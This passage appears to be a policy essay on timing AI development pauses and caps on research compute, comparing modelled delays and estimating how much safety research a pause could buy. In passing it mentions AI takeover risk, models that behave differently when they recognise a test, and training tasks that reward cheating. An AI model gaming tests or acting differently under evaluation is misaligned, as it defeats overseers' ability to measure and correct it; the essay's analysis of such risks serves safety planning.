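If potential does not grow during the pause, no overhang builds up, and pausing at level 8 no longer shortens the time spent in the critical range. Limiting the developer to one level a month after the restart gives the same result, however much potential grows. Pausing at level 12 works well in every case, because most of the extra time comes from the pause itself.

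In practice, nobody knows exactly where the critical range is. Suppose it is equally likely to be levels 7 to 11 or levels 10 to 14. Pausing at level 12 gives nine months if the range is 10 to 14 but only four if it is 7 to 11, because the developer has already passed it, for an average of 6.5. Pausing at level 10 gives eight months if the range is 10 to 14 and 9.5 if it is 7 to 11, for an average of 8.75. Developers that cannot stop quickly also have reason to start early. If the range is 10 to 14, a developer that needs three months to stop and begins at level 12 stops at level 15, after the range, whereas one that begins at level 10 stops at level 13, still inside it. So the developer should aim for the early part of the range, even though a perfectly timed pause would come later.

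Spending more time in the range isn't automatically safer, because the developer has a dangerous model throughout. Six months at level 12 help only if the developer keeps the model secure and uses the time well.

### A full stop or a limit on research

A full stop to training, for example through a rule that all computing power must serve outside customers, is easier to enforce than a partial one. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until regulators can allow some training again. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, and prefers an adjustable speed. He could easily be right about the pause at level 8.

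The alternative is to cap the share of computing power that companies may use for capability research, as SB 27 would. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

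Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company at full speed uses 66% of its computing power for capability research. Cutting this to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. It then grows as fast as before, so limiting research to a fixed share of compute delays it only once.

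A lasting reduction in growth would have a larger effect. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their model, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of this length, and the delay is longer for each later milestone. Using OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth slows from about 2028, they predict that agents able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. They assume that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing power, so their model may be badly wrong for the period that worries Dean and Larsen. But it is some evidence that a cap on the absolute amount of research compute would hold AI back for longer than a cap on the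 percentage.

A constant cap also adds most of its time at lower capability levels. Early steps each take many months, so slowing research by a given factor adds many months. Later, when AI does most of the research, a step may take only weeks, and the same factor adds only weeks. The table uses Gan's equations for his 18-month path, on which capability research normally gets half of all compute, to compare three ways of slowing down. It lists the months a developer takes to cross each half of the capability scale.

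| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 15% cap throughout | 21.9 months | 3.5 months | 25.4 months |
| Six-month stop at the halfway point | 15.1 months | 8.1 months | 23.2 months |
| 5% cap in the second half only | 15.1 months | 7.9 months | 23.0 months |

The 15% cap delays the final AI by 7.4 months but adds only about 0.6 months to the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. A six-month stop at the halfway point delays the final AI by less and adds more than five months to the second half. It creates a small overhang, because the developer has more chips when it restarts and finishes in 2.1 months the work that would otherwise have taken 2.9.

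A much tighter cap that applies only in the second half gives almost the same result as the stop, without the rush at the end. However, the government would have to know when the second half begins, which is easy to misjudge. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjusting the limits as those capabilities rise. This seems better than a fixed percentage.

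An early cap still has some advantages over a late stop. It takes effect at once, gives auditors practice, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the critical moment. A company with poor security may also need the extra time at lower capability levels to improve it.

### What safety work would fill the time

Some of the work doesn't need a strong model and can start now. Engineers know reasonably well how to build stronger sandboxes, protect weights and repair training tasks that reward cheating. If they finish this before a model reaches the critical range, they can use a later pause for questions they can only answer by studying that model, such as whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or what its internal activity shows about its aims.

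It is very uncertain how much safety research during a pause would reduce the danger. Gan's paper on risk ceilings sets a limit close to a 1% chance of catastrophe a month, and its final model, without any safety knowledge, is about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. Reaching the limit would take 5.8 halvings of the danger. With all of a developer's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take about 17 months. A six-month pause would allow about two halvings, which leaves a quarter of the original danger. Gan fitted the speed of this research to a guess, so the true speed could be several times higher or lower.

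During a pause, a lack of trained researchers and time would probably limit safety research more than a lack of computing power. A company can give its chips to safety researchers within days or weeks, but it can't train hundreds of new researchers that quickly, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Bostrom expects the easiest discoveries to come first, so the tenth month of a pause would achieve less than the second.

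The argument for waiting also depends on having strong models to help with the research. A developer that has paused because it distrusts its best model can study that model but would have to use an older one for help, losing part of the windfall that Bostrom expects. A developer that pauses before anything has gone wrong can still use its best model for help, provided it has good reason to trust the model.

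The developer also has to decide when it has learned enough. Bostrom models this with tests that a system has the same chance of failing as it has of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe passes such a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so a single pass does little to show which one the developer has. He finds that choosing when to launch based on the results works better than fixing a date in advance, since the developer can stop testing early if the tests go well and continue if they don't. But a developer with only six months may have to decide before it has enough results.
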